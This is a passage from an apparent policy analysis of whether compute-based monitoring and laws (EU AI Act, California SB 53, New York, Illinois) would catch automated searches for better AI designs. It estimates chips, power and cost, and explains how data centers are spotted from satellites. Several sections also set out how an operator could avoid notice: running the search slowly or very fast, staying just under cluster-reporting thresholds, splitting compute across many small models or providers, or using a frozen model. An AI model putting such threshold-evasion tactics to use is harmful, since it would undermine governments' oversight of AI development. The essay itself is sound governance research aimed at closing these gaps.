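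Assuming a single chip is a simplification in the model-driven case. A language model that uses 200 billion weights for each token does not fit in the memory of one H100, so the operator would rent a server with at least eight. At the assumed speed, eight chips would take three and a half hours. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, eight would finish in a day and a half. The operator could also pay the model's owner for each token instead of renting hardware.

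These corrections raise or lower the results by a factor of two or three. The from-scratch and population cases differ by a factor of 10,000, and the population and model-driven cases by a factor of 2.5 million, so better assumptions would not change which of them is conspicuous.

### What existing hardware could run

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If all of those chips did nothing else, the from-scratch case would take four years. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, which hold perhaps 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, need up to 20.4 GW in total, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The from-scratch case needs 22 times as much power as all 99 sites together. Building its data centers would cost more than 13 years of worldwide spending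 on AI infrastructure at the 2026 rate of close to $1 trillion a year.

This search would be conspicuous, but that is of little use to regulators yet because nobody can run it today. That could change within the period a government plans for. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would hold the equivalent of 320 million H100s in about four and a half years. Money would probably run out first, although each dollar also buys more computing over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If the whole cost of a data center fell that fast for five years, $13.5 trillion would shrink to under $2 trillion.

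The population case would fit inside one existing building, Colossus 2, and take up about 2% of it. OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5, a language model released in February 2025, was probably larger. Epoch AI thinks it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

An operator can avoid attention in this case by running the search slowly or by finishing it quickly. Spread over a year, the search would need 8,000 chips and 11 MW. An operator with enough money could instead take over all of Colossus 2 and finish in two days. That would be hard with ten generations of 100 candidates, because each candidate would have to train on nearly 15,000 chips for less than five hours. With a single generation of 1,000, each candidate would train on about 1,500 chips for the full two days, which is an ordinary way to train a model of that size.

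The model-driven case uses one chip and about 39 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a day and a half, which is too little for an outsider to notice. Training the language model used enough chips to be noticeable, but that happened earlier and usually in somebody else's data center. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

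### How outsiders find a data center

Very large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers start with company announcements, news stories and social media, then look at satellite images. They tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units with big fans, backup generators and electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

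Satellite images also allow rough estimates of how much power a data center's computers use. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which the cooling equipment must be able to remove. Researchers estimate each cooling unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, then use that to work out the power of the computers inside. For one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document implied almost exactly the same number.

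The method can also go wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated one building's power at 1.5 GW, far too much for its size. Overall, Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

Records provide some of the missing information. A data center's diesel generators pollute the air, so it normally needs an air-quality permit. Local governments often publish the permit documents, which can include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers. Once the site is running, the electricity company knows from its meters how much power the site uses.

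Construction gives the most useful warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction began. If a search required a new site of that size, governments would have about that long to notice the site and ask what it was for, but they would get no such warning if the search fit into an existing site.

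A building made specially for the population case might not attract attention either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities and lack the telltale equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally includes only sites planned to reach about 100 MW. The population case needs 45 MW, or less per site if the operator divides the chips among several places. A building's design can also make it harder to notice. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of its own AI chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each building.

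### What capacity leaves out

Even a precise power estimate reveals little about the chips. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still show whether construction matches what a company has announced, and can support broad estimates of capacity.

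A recent correction supports Heim and Pilz on chip types. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 the organization cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000. Epoch had revised its view of which chips were inside, while its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 MW to 197 MW. An analyst who converted the site's power into search compute using the earlier chip assumption would have been off by almost a factor of two, even with an accurate power figure.

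Outsiders also cannot easily tell who is using the chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies and often keep the details secret. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older data center near Colossus 2, but the building would look the same from above before and after the deal. Electricity records might show that the computers were busy, but they would not reveal a search, because computers are also busy when they answer questions from the public.

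Governments could also track chip sales. Because the market is so concentrated, a government that knew every buyer would have a good idea of who could run a big search. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, and notes that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. But he worries about the absolute number that goes missing. The population case needs only about one in 600 of the chips sold by the end of 2025. If governments knew the location of 99% of those chips, the other 1% would be enough for six such searches at once.

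China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But if the chips were smuggled, then even at $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, more than twice what the population case needs.

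### Most research compute already goes to experiments

An operator who already owns a large cluster doesn't need to hide a search physically, because it would be a small part of a much bigger research budget. Denain and Wu compared three AI companies' spending on research and development compute with their spending on final training runs, which produce the models they release. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%.

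The OpenAI estimate starts from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. They listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion altogether. It then estimated that the final training runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and other models of that period cost about $500 million in total. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, models OpenAI never released, and other research.

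Each of these steps could be wrong, and the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. The percentages also measure spending, and Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of FLOP is probably lower. Still, the Chinese figures show the same pattern, and they are based on disclosures the companies made when they went public.

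At $140 million, the population case would have been about 3% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, excluding final training runs. It would be about 0.3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn about it unless the company disclosed it, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

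The share of compute spent on experiments also weakens the contrast between searches and ordinary AI development. A laboratory that trains many small models, keeps the methods that work and uses them in the next round is running an outer loop in which people do the selection. Automating that selection would bring existing research much closer to a population-based search without requiring more chips.

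### How long a search would last

The argument's third premise is that the search takes long enough for governments to respond before it ends. Needing a huge amount of compute doesn't guarantee this, because a developer who faces a very long training run is usually better off waiting to start it.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting pays. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants as much compute as possible by a certain deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, but starting later lets the developer buy better chips. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, then a run of length T that ends at the deadline delivers an amount proportional to

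T × e^(−gT)

The total work done by the deadline is proportional to T × e^(−gT), where T is the running time in years and e^(−gT) is the penalty for buying the chips T years before the deadline. This product is greatest when its derivative, e^(−gT) × (1 − gT), equals zero, which happens at T = 1/g. A run longer than that would do less total work than one that started later on better chips.

Better software and bigger budgets reward waiting in the same way, and their growth rates add up:

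T = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

Each rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. For example, if software becomes three times as efficient each year, its rate is ln 3, or 1.10. Epoch AI has since updated the yearly multiples for hardware and software to 1.35 and 3, and estimates that the cost of frontier training multiplies by 3.5 each year.

| | Rates used in 2022 | Recent rates |
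|---|---|---|
| Hardware growth | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Software growth | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Spending growth | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Longest sensible run, hardware only | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Hardware and software | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| All three | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |

Training runs are getting close to these limits. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027.

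The formula describes an incentive that matters most to developers in a race. Anyone who trains for much longer than T should lose to a rival who starts later. A developer without rivals can take longer, and one who cannot buy better chips, perhaps because of export controls, gains less by waiting. By contrast, someone who rents hardware has a reason to wait even longer and then run the job quickly on many more chips just before the deadline. Population-based searches suit that approach well because their candidates are independent.

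The 4.5-month limit assumes that the developer keeps the same chips throughout the run. Sevilla and colleagues also considered a developer who keeps buying new chips as the budget grows. If only hardware improves and spending grows, the limit goes back up to 3.6 years at the 2022 rates, because the developer no longer has a reason to wait for a bigger budget before starting. Adding software progress lowers the limit to 10.2 months, because they assumed that the training method stays fixed during the run. At the recent rates, that limit is a little over six months.

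A population-based search is more flexible because every candidate is a separate job, so the operator can train the next one on newer chips without interrupting anything. Breakdowns also matter less, because a broken server usually interrupts one candidate while the others continue. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta's engineers, while training a language model called OPT, could not keep 128 servers running for more than a day or two at a time.

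Such a search can often adopt better software between generations as well. Changing how candidates train may make new scores hard to compare with old ones, but the program can score the survivors again. If software improves freely throughout, the formula becomes

T = ln(1 + s/h) / s

where s is the growth rate of software and h that of hardware. With the recent rates, T is about 17 months. It stays below the 3.3 years for hardware alone because work done late, with better software, counts for so much more than early work that starting sooner adds little. So the longest-run limit does apply to a search that can upgrade as it goes, but it is nearly four times looser than 4.5 months. This helps the argument a little, since a search that lasts 17 months leaves more time to respond. Nothing forces the operator to use all that time, though.

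Generations are a more reliable source of delay. Candidates in the same generation can train in parallel, but the next generation can't start until they have been scored. The from-scratch case has 1,000 generations, so finishing in 90 days would leave 130 minutes for each. Training one candidate takes 10^24 FLOP, which would require 320,000 chips to finish in that time, and no current method would use that many chips efficiently on one candidate. If each generation took a week, the search would last 19 years however many chips the operator bought. Searches that replace one candidate at a time are also slow when the line of descent is long, because a candidate can't train until its parent has.

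A search like that would leave governments ample time, but its operator would have a strong reason to find a method with fewer generations. In the population case, ten generations of a week each take ten weeks, while a single generation takes only as long as training one candidate, provided there are enough chips to train all the candidates at once.

### The same compute can suddenly be enough

Estimating warning time from compute assumes that searches become more dangerous as they get bigger. Clune argues that this could fail because an AI-GA needs the right combination of building blocks as well as enough compute. Researchers might run searches of a certain size for years without much of interest happening, then combine the right parts and start an open-ended process with the same amount of compute. He compares this with the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment,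 goes to sleep and wakes to find she has created sentient life. He thinks the story is far more plausible for AI-GAs than for the manual approach.

In 2019, Clune did not expect this to happen soon, and he thought there would be signs of much progress first. But he also thought a large jump could come when nobody believed an AI-GA was in sight. He gives no probabilities and makes no detailed case for either expectation. His warning still carries some weight because it counts against his own proposal for more research on AI-GAs.

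If the jump occurs, hardware monitoring will give no warning, because the successful search uses the same chips, power and building as the failed one that ran the month before. Clune expects signs of progress such as candidates that learn new tasks faster or invent harder problems for one another. The people running the search could see these signs in their results, but outsiders would learn of them only if those people published or reported them. Clune adds that the first scientist to succeed may not know until afterwards that she has found the key ingredients. In that case, even an operator who wanted to warn the government would have nothing unusual to report beforehand.

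## How existing rules count a search's compute

The argument's fourth premise is that rules can cover a search. In current AI laws, compute thresholds apply to individual models. A search spreads its compute over many models, and some searches train no model at all, so whether such a law applies depends on which FLOP officials add together. The laws' definitions do not mention searches, so an analyst has to reason from provisions that lawmakers wrote with a single large training run in mind.

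### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules.

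The Act refers to "cumulative" compute but doesn't fully list what counts toward the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply much of the detail. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A company that generates 100 pieces of private training data and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. A company that merges several trained networks, or starts training from an existing network's weights, should count the compute that produced those weights.

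Providers may leave out purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating a model, and the training of helper models, such as one that grades the main model's answers. Exploratory research doesn't count if it improves the model only through lessons people learn from it, such as a better training method.

All this is the Commission's interpretation, and it does not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

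The guidelines also limit which models count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training and an ability to produce text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. A model trained only to play video games falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP. The candidates in a search like POET, which learn to move around simulated worlds, could fall outside for the same reason. The Commission makes an exception for a model that proves truly general without meeting the rule of thumb, but a search in simulated worlds might not produce such a model until it succeeded.

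### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a developer adds up the compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning or other major changes. The definitions do not cover artificial training data or discarded runs, and they leave open whether a developer has to add up the compute of separate models.

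A developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic facts about it on release and report serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company.

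New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's definitions. The state will enforce it from January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the act also covered models made by distillation, in which a new model learns from a frontier model's outputs. That version could have covered a search whose candidates learned from a large chatbot, however small each candidate was.

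The earlier version also counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute altogether. The population case costs $140 million in total but only $140,000 per candidate, so it would have fallen below the single-model threshold. Legislators dropped the distillation clause and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

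Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and the same $500 million revenue test, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In all three states, the heavier duties apply only to developers with both a model above the threshold and high revenue, so the revenue test narrows the laws. Those duties don't apply to a high-revenue company that runs a huge search over small models unless it has also trained a model above the threshold.

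### One model or a thousand

If the population case's 1,000 candidates count as separate models, each has used 10^23 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the EU threshold and a thousandth of the American one. If the whole search counts as training the winner, the winner has used 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the EU threshold and exactly equal to the American one, so one more candidate would put the search over the American threshold.

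Where candidates inherit trained weights from their parents, an intermediate rule could count the winner and its ancestors but not the other candidates. The table is based on the assumption that each candidate has one parent, with ten generations in the population case and 1,000 in the from-scratch case.

| What the rule counts | From-scratch case | Population case | Model-driven case |
|---|---|---|---|
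| One candidate | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | no training |
| The winner and the ancestors whose weights it inherited | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | no training |
| Every candidate | 10^30 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | no training |

Existing rules are fairly clear about inherited weights. The EU guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights that a model starts from. California's law counts the compute for the original training run plus any major changes to an earlier model, and a child model that starts as an altered copy of its parent fits that description well.

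Counting ancestors can give odd results, though. Suppose that each generation has 100 candidates, that only the best 20 become parents, and that every child merges the weights of two parents. After ten generations, the winner has two parents and four grandparents, and the number of ancestors doubles with each earlier generation until it reaches the limit of 20. The winner's family tree includes up to 131 networks, counting itself, and training them all took up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. If each child had only one parent, the total for an equally capable winner would be a tenth of the threshold.

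The discarded candidates account for most of a search's compute, and the law is much less clear about them. There is a good case for counting them under the EU guidelines. If a company has to count 90 rejected pieces of training data because it needed them to find the best ten, it should also count 999 rejected networks that it needed to find the best one. The exception for exploratory research fits poorly, because it covers compute that helps only through what people learn. In an automated search, the program selects the candidates, and people may learn nothing.

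However, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its "large pre-training run", which may follow smaller experimental runs. A company could therefore argue that a search's discarded candidates were experiments. This argument would be most convincing if the search produced only a design and engineers then trained a new, larger network to that design from scratch, as Real and colleagues did with their evolved image classifier. No weights would pass from the search to the product, and the large run would be easy to identify. If the company released the winning candidate itself, all the runs would be the same size, and it would be hard to tell which was the large one.

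The guidelines therefore seem to favor counting the compute of the whole search when the winning model is itself the product, and only the final training when the search produces a design. A company could still argue for the smaller number in either case, and would have an incentive to do so.

California's law gives less support for counting all of a search's compute. Its definition refers to a foundation model and its original training run, both in the singular, and has no general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities. On the natural reading, compute used on discarded candidates doesn't count. New York and Illinois borrowed California's approach, so the population case probably falls below the threshold in all three states.

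The from-scratch search would take 100,000 times as much compute as the EU threshold, but each of its candidates would use only a tenth of that threshold. A search for learning rules has little use for inherited weights, and if candidates don't inherit them, a project that draws 450 gigawatts might never train a model that the thresholds cover. Governments would certainly notice such a project and could pass a new law, but existing laws might not apply to it.

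The Commission can designate a model that used less compute than its threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. To do so, the Commission must know that the model exists and what it can do, which for a model produced by a search will often be only after the search has finished.

The duty to notify works differently for a search. The Act's drafters reasoned that training takes a lot of planning, so a provider will know in advance whether a model will cross the compute threshold. The operator of a search knows its total budget in advance, but not which candidates will produce offspring. If the law counts the compute spent on a candidate's ancestors, the operator finds out whether a candidate crosses the threshold only as the search runs. The guidelines require providers who expect to stay below the threshold to keep checking, and a search program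 could do this automatically because it can record every candidate's parents.

### Scoring candidates and searching with a frozen model

EU providers may leave out evaluation compute only if the evaluation is purely diagnostic and does not improve the model. In a search, scores determine which candidates survive, which affects how capable the winner is. The general rule about contributions to capability therefore suggests counting the compute used for scoring. California's definition of training compute doesn't address whether scoring counts.

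In the population case, it hardly matters whether a rule counts the compute used to score candidates. Running a network with 10 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of what it took to train. In the from-scratch case, the search scores a candidate by how well it learns over its lifetime, so training and scoring are mostly the same activity. An operator therefore could not exclude the compute for scoring without also excluding the compute for learning.

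The model-driven search uses no training compute. Under the EU guidelines, someone other than the frozen language model's developer who runs the search would count as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than about a third of the model's original training compute. If they can't find out or estimate that amount, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Even if officials counted the compute used to write the programs, it would come to about 1/80,000 of that cutoff.

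The same work can count if the company uses the 10,000 programs as private training data for a new model. Under the guidelines, it should then count the compute for writing all of them, including the rejected ones. The compute for writing the best program does not count if that program is itself the product.

How the rules apply also depends on who runs the search. When the company that trained the language model develops it further, the guidelines treat that work as part of the same model's life. If the model is above the threshold, the company must already assess its risks continuously. California's law similarly requires a large developer's risk plan to cover internal use of its frontier models. Existing law therefore applies most clearly when a big laboratory uses its own best model to search for better AI programs, although this search uses the least compute of the three cases. A customer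 who rents access to the same model for the same search has no such duty under these laws.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of rules for AI after training, reports that every threshold regime it reviewed, including the EU's, ignores the compute spent running a model. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists four ways to keep a capable model below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or spend more compute running the model. A search can use all four, but only some of them add to the compute total that the rules count.

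### A revoked order and a proposed ban

The American threshold of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois adopted the order's number. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on genetic data, on the assumption that dangerous biological models could be much smaller.

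The order also set a hardware threshold, which the state laws do not. Cloud companies had to report computing clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast internal networks, as Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The rule applied however many models a cluster trained, so it didn't matter whether a search counted as one model or a thousand. But reaching the threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at their top 16-bit speed. The population case needs 32,000 for 90 days, and an operator with just under 100,000 could finish it in about a month without triggering the rule.

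The strictest proposal is a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. If each candidate were counted separately, those in the population case would still be legal, at a tenth of MIRI's limit, and those in the from-scratch case would be exactly at the limit.

The proposal includes other controls besides the ceiling. In the version that MIRI's Peter Barnett describes, states would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes the ceiling easier to evade. An automated search for better AI is research of that kind, so the agreement could forbid it regardless of how much compute each candidate used.

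Model-driven search would be hard to police because running existing models would stay legal. The chips would be answering prompts, which is permitted, but for a forbidden purpose. Barnett suggests that governments could track AI researchers and regularly interview them, but he admits that this would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. Model-driven search is an early form of such automated research.

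### The dispute over thresholds

Critics attacked compute thresholds long before anyone applied them to searches. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, policy analyst Dean Ball argued that a threshold gives companies another reason to reduce compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. He granted that banking rules based on a bank's size also create many bad incentives, but companies at least generally want to grow.

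Ball also thinks regulators face a bad choice as AI develops. If they keep raising the threshold to match the biggest models, it will cover only a few large companies, which already test their models for danger. Smaller companies will soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If regulators leave the threshold where it is, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would stop using thresholds to trigger regulation of models, but would accept reporting requirements at the frontier.

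One of Ball's examples is an evolutionary search by Sakana AI, a Japanese company, which merged open-source models into a new one that did better on benchmarks than the originals, using very little new compute. The EU guidelines, which appeared after Ball's essay, partly address this example because they count the compute behind merged weights. But it isn't clear who would have to report that compute. The total could be above the threshold even if whoever merged the models used much less than a third of the original compute, and so might not count as a provider.

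Ansari reports a more basic objection from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist. She thinks the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, partly because people can make a model more capable after training. If she is right, no compute threshold will work for long.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models officials examine more closely, but they think other evidence should determine what a developer has to do. Compute suits this role because it takes little effort to measure and developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet.

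These positions are closer than they look. Hooker and Ball show that a model below the threshold may be dangerous, and Heim and Koessler can accept this as long as officials have other ways to find such a model. Ball, by supporting frontier reporting, concedes that a large amount of compute is worth knowing about. The two sides disagree most about how much the threshold will miss, which depends on how fast compute requirements fall.

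A compute threshold can miss a population search that used a lot of compute, because the law divides the total into 1,000 parts. Neither side dwells on this problem. The usual complaint is that thresholds miss capable models that took little compute to make. Lawmakers could fix the population case by applying the threshold to the project's total compute. No counting rule would fix the model-driven case, because the total there is small.

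Any such fix would rely on honest reports, because, as Ansari's hardware paper points out, existing regimes depend on compute figures from developers and have no independent technical way to check them. This is a bigger weakness for searches than for ordinary training, since a developer could report every number accurately and still decide for itself where one model ends and the next begins.

### Rules that would reach a search

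A simple alternative is to regulate the developer. If every company above a certain size had to manage the risks of all its AI research, it wouldn't matter whether a search trained one model or a thousand. The three state laws partly take this approach, but they still apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP.

Illinois goes slightly further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit will cover compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it. An auditor could ask how a company decided what counts as one model. But if the law doesn't apply to a search, the search can't violate it, and a 90-day search can start and finish between two audits.

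Rules based on company size also miss new companies. A start-up could raise the $140 million for the population case from investors before it had any revenue. California's SB 53 includes a legislative finding that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. Clune observes that small teams can start work on AI-generating algorithms right away, which suggests that this gap could matter in practice.

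Governments could instead require companies to report their total research compute. A large search would then count in full, including discarded candidates. Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records for billing, such as how many chips each customer used and for how long. Ansari's hardware paper describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approached a threshold, without looking at its data or code. The proposal wouldn't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer could stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several providers.

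A yearly total is also not very informative for a big laboratory. The population case would have been about 3% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so the total would hide it. A report broken down by project would show more, but companies would regard it as a trade secret, so it would probably have to go to a regulator in confidence, as California's summaries of internal risk already do. The model-driven case costs about $56 to run, so no reasonable rule would require companies to report it.

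Rules on internal use would cover what a company does with AI before it releases anything. Such rules matter for search because an operator may never release the results and may just use them to run the next search. The EU guidelines treat internal use as putting a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. An AI that only designs better AI inside a laboratory might meet neither condition. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release. The text is unclear about how long a company could keep a search's products in that category.

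California covers internal use more directly, but only for models above 10^26 FLOP. Developers must submit summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. That might be enough for a long search, but an operator with a very large cluster could finish the population case in two days.

The state laws also apply only to developers with some connection to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any developer, wherever it is based, whose models are available to people in California, New York or Illinois. A foreign laboratory that keeps its search and the results to itself has no such users.

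Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory would come closest to seeing the search itself. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this arrangement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed his company to it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. An evaluator with access to experimental results could notice the early signs of progress that Clune expects. They could also notice a model-driven search if someone told them about it or they could see which jobs were running.

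These commitments are voluntary and cover only two companies. Their value depends on how much the evaluators may see, whom they may tell, and whether they can do so before a search finishes. The commitments would also miss a search by a start-up, a government or a customer who rents a model. Evaluators would be most useful inside large laboratories, where the compute argument is weakest because ordinary work hides a search. Compute reporting is better for detecting newcomers, since one that suddenly rents 32,000 chips stands out.

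By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold on a project's total compute does well on both criteria, because the operator sets the budget beforehand and outsiders can relate the total to a physical cluster. A rule based on family trees would do badly, because nobody knows the tree in advance and outsiders can't see it.

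### Effects on the kind of AI that people build

A compute limit can also change which research people do. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Matthew Barnett (2022) argues that restricting compute will lead to a different kind of general AI than restricting data, and that one may be easier to make safe than the other. He was objecting to copyright rules that would limit training data, and he didn't say what kind of AI restricting compute would produce. But his argument implies that a limit that slows AI down could still leave people worse off if it favors a more dangerous design.

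Whether a compute limit encourages or discourages population-based search depends on how the rule counts compute. A limit on compute per model favors such search because it burdens one large training run but not 1,000 small ones. A limit on total compute discourages it, because a search uses most of its compute on candidates it discards. That limit would push researchers toward hand-designed pipelines or toward searches that use less compute, such as those in which a pretrained model proposes the candidates. If Clune is right that the products of an AI-generating algorithm would be especially hard to understand, then the per-model limit in current law favors the wrong approach.

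Pushing researchers toward efficiency has risks. In the comments on Matthew Barnett's essay, John Maxwell suggests that discouraging data-intensive methods might make AI research more accessible and harder to control, and Barnett agrees. Limiting compute could have the same effect. If a limit led researchers to find a search method 1,000 times cheaper, the population case would cost about $140,000, and researchers would still have the method if governments later lifted the limit. Barnett also mentions that lifting a restriction could cause a sudden burst of progress.

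Maxwell also sees a possible benefit in scarcity, which might force researchers to find more robust methods that work with less data. It is hard to say whether limited compute would have the same effect. Researchers running a search with little compute might use better-understood components, or they might just test each candidate less thoroughly.

All of these effects depend on how much a limit burdens the people it applies to. The state laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and California caps its fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster. A laboratory that spends $140 million on a search is unlikely to redesign it to avoid those requirements and fines. The effect on research is probably small under today's laws. It would be much larger under a ban like the one MIRI proposes, which would stop any project above the compute ceiling.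 This may be why the proposal restricts research as well as compute.

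## How fast the compute requirement falls

Legal thresholds are fixed numbers of FLOP, but the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. Ansari's hardware paper lists this among the main threats to governing AI through compute. A search that takes 10^30 FLOP today could take far less in five years. Researchers' estimates of the rate of decline range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

The rate at which the compute requirement falls is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If a score that once took 3 × 10^22 FLOP of training now takes 10^22, efficiency has tripled. The name is slightly misleading, because better training data counts as well as better algorithms.

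### How researchers measure it

Researchers use models that companies have already released to estimate how fast the compute requirement falls. Training old and new designs side by side at full size would be the cleanest method, but it would cost too much. For each released model, researchers need the training compute, the release date and some measure of capability. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare a new model with an old one.

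Some researchers pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through those points to estimate the yearly reduction in required compute. Each line may be based on only a few models, and according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, this method has occasionally produced implausible estimates, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

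Others fit one equation to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model's error when predicting the next token of a text, and described it as

error = A / (n × N)^α + B / (d × D)^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The multipliers n and d grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a newer model counts as if it had more weights and data than it does. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows as fast as n × d. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall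 of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

### Estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold

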